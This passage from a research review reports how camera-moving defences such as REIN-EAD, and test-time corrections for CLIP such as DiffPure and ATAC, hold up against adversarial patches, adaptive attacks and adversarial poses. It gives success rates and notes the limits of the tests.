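The object test used 3D scans with an adversarial patch in the texture, covering 20% of the object's bounding box from the front. Patches computed by expectation over transformation fooled the undefended classifier 93.7% of the time and REIN-EAD 4.2% of the time. For patches computed with MeshAdv, REIN-EAD lowered the success rate from 96.2% to 4.3%. Accuracy without an attack stayed at about 88%, so REIN-EAD's extra views didn't reduce it, whereas 3DPure's reconstruction did.

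Yang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the REIN-EAD defence. Because this attacker can't easily predict the camera's path, the attack optimises a patch over many possible movements. It succeeded 29.0% of the time, about seven times as often as attacks designed without that knowledge. The best of the other defences tested let 45.1% of attacks succeed. The researchers designed this attack themselves, and a different attack might succeed more often.

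In a related test on faces, the strongest patches succeeded 77% of the time against a system that simply combined views from random camera movements, compared with 7% against REIN-EAD. A system therefore has to learn how to combine the views and where to look next, not just collect more pictures.

Yang and colleagues got these results in simulation with a Swin classifier they had fine-tuned on the scanned objects, so the results don't show how well the method would protect a zero-shot model. The camera could also move up to 90 degrees to either side, where a patch on the front is almost invisible. For faces, Yang and colleagues limited the angles to stop the system from hiding the patch this way. They did not test an object with an adversarial texture on every side, which would leave the camera no clean view to move to.

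Moving the camera might work well against an adversarial pose. AdvDreamer's worst poses seem to occupy small regions, so a short move could be enough to get out of one. But the defender has to control the camera, and a company that accepts photographs from customers doesn't.

### Corrections for CLIP at test time

Some defences for CLIP work only at inference time and need no retraining. One of them, ATAC (Su and Balogh, 2025), corrects the vector that CLIP's image encoder produces. Su and Balogh tested it against pixel-bounded attacks. We found no tests of such a correction against adversarial poses or whole-surface textures.

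A defence that works against pixel changes may not work even against patches. DiffPure, an older method, adds noise to a picture and uses a diffusion model to remove it, along with any faint adversarial pattern. In tests by Päivänsalo and colleagues, its stronger setting raised CLIP's accuracy on CO3D from 3.6% to 59.3% under a pixel-bounded attack. With a patch on the object, DiffPure raised accuracy only from 8.4% to 10.4%, because a patch is large and vivid enough to survive the cleaning. An object's unusual pose should survive too, since removing noise from a picture doesn't rotate the object.

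We found no defence published in 2026 that protects zero-shot classifiers against adversarial viewpoints. Omniview-Tuning, from 2024, is still the most direct attempt, and we know of no test of it on SigLIP 2 or other CLIP-type models released since 2025.
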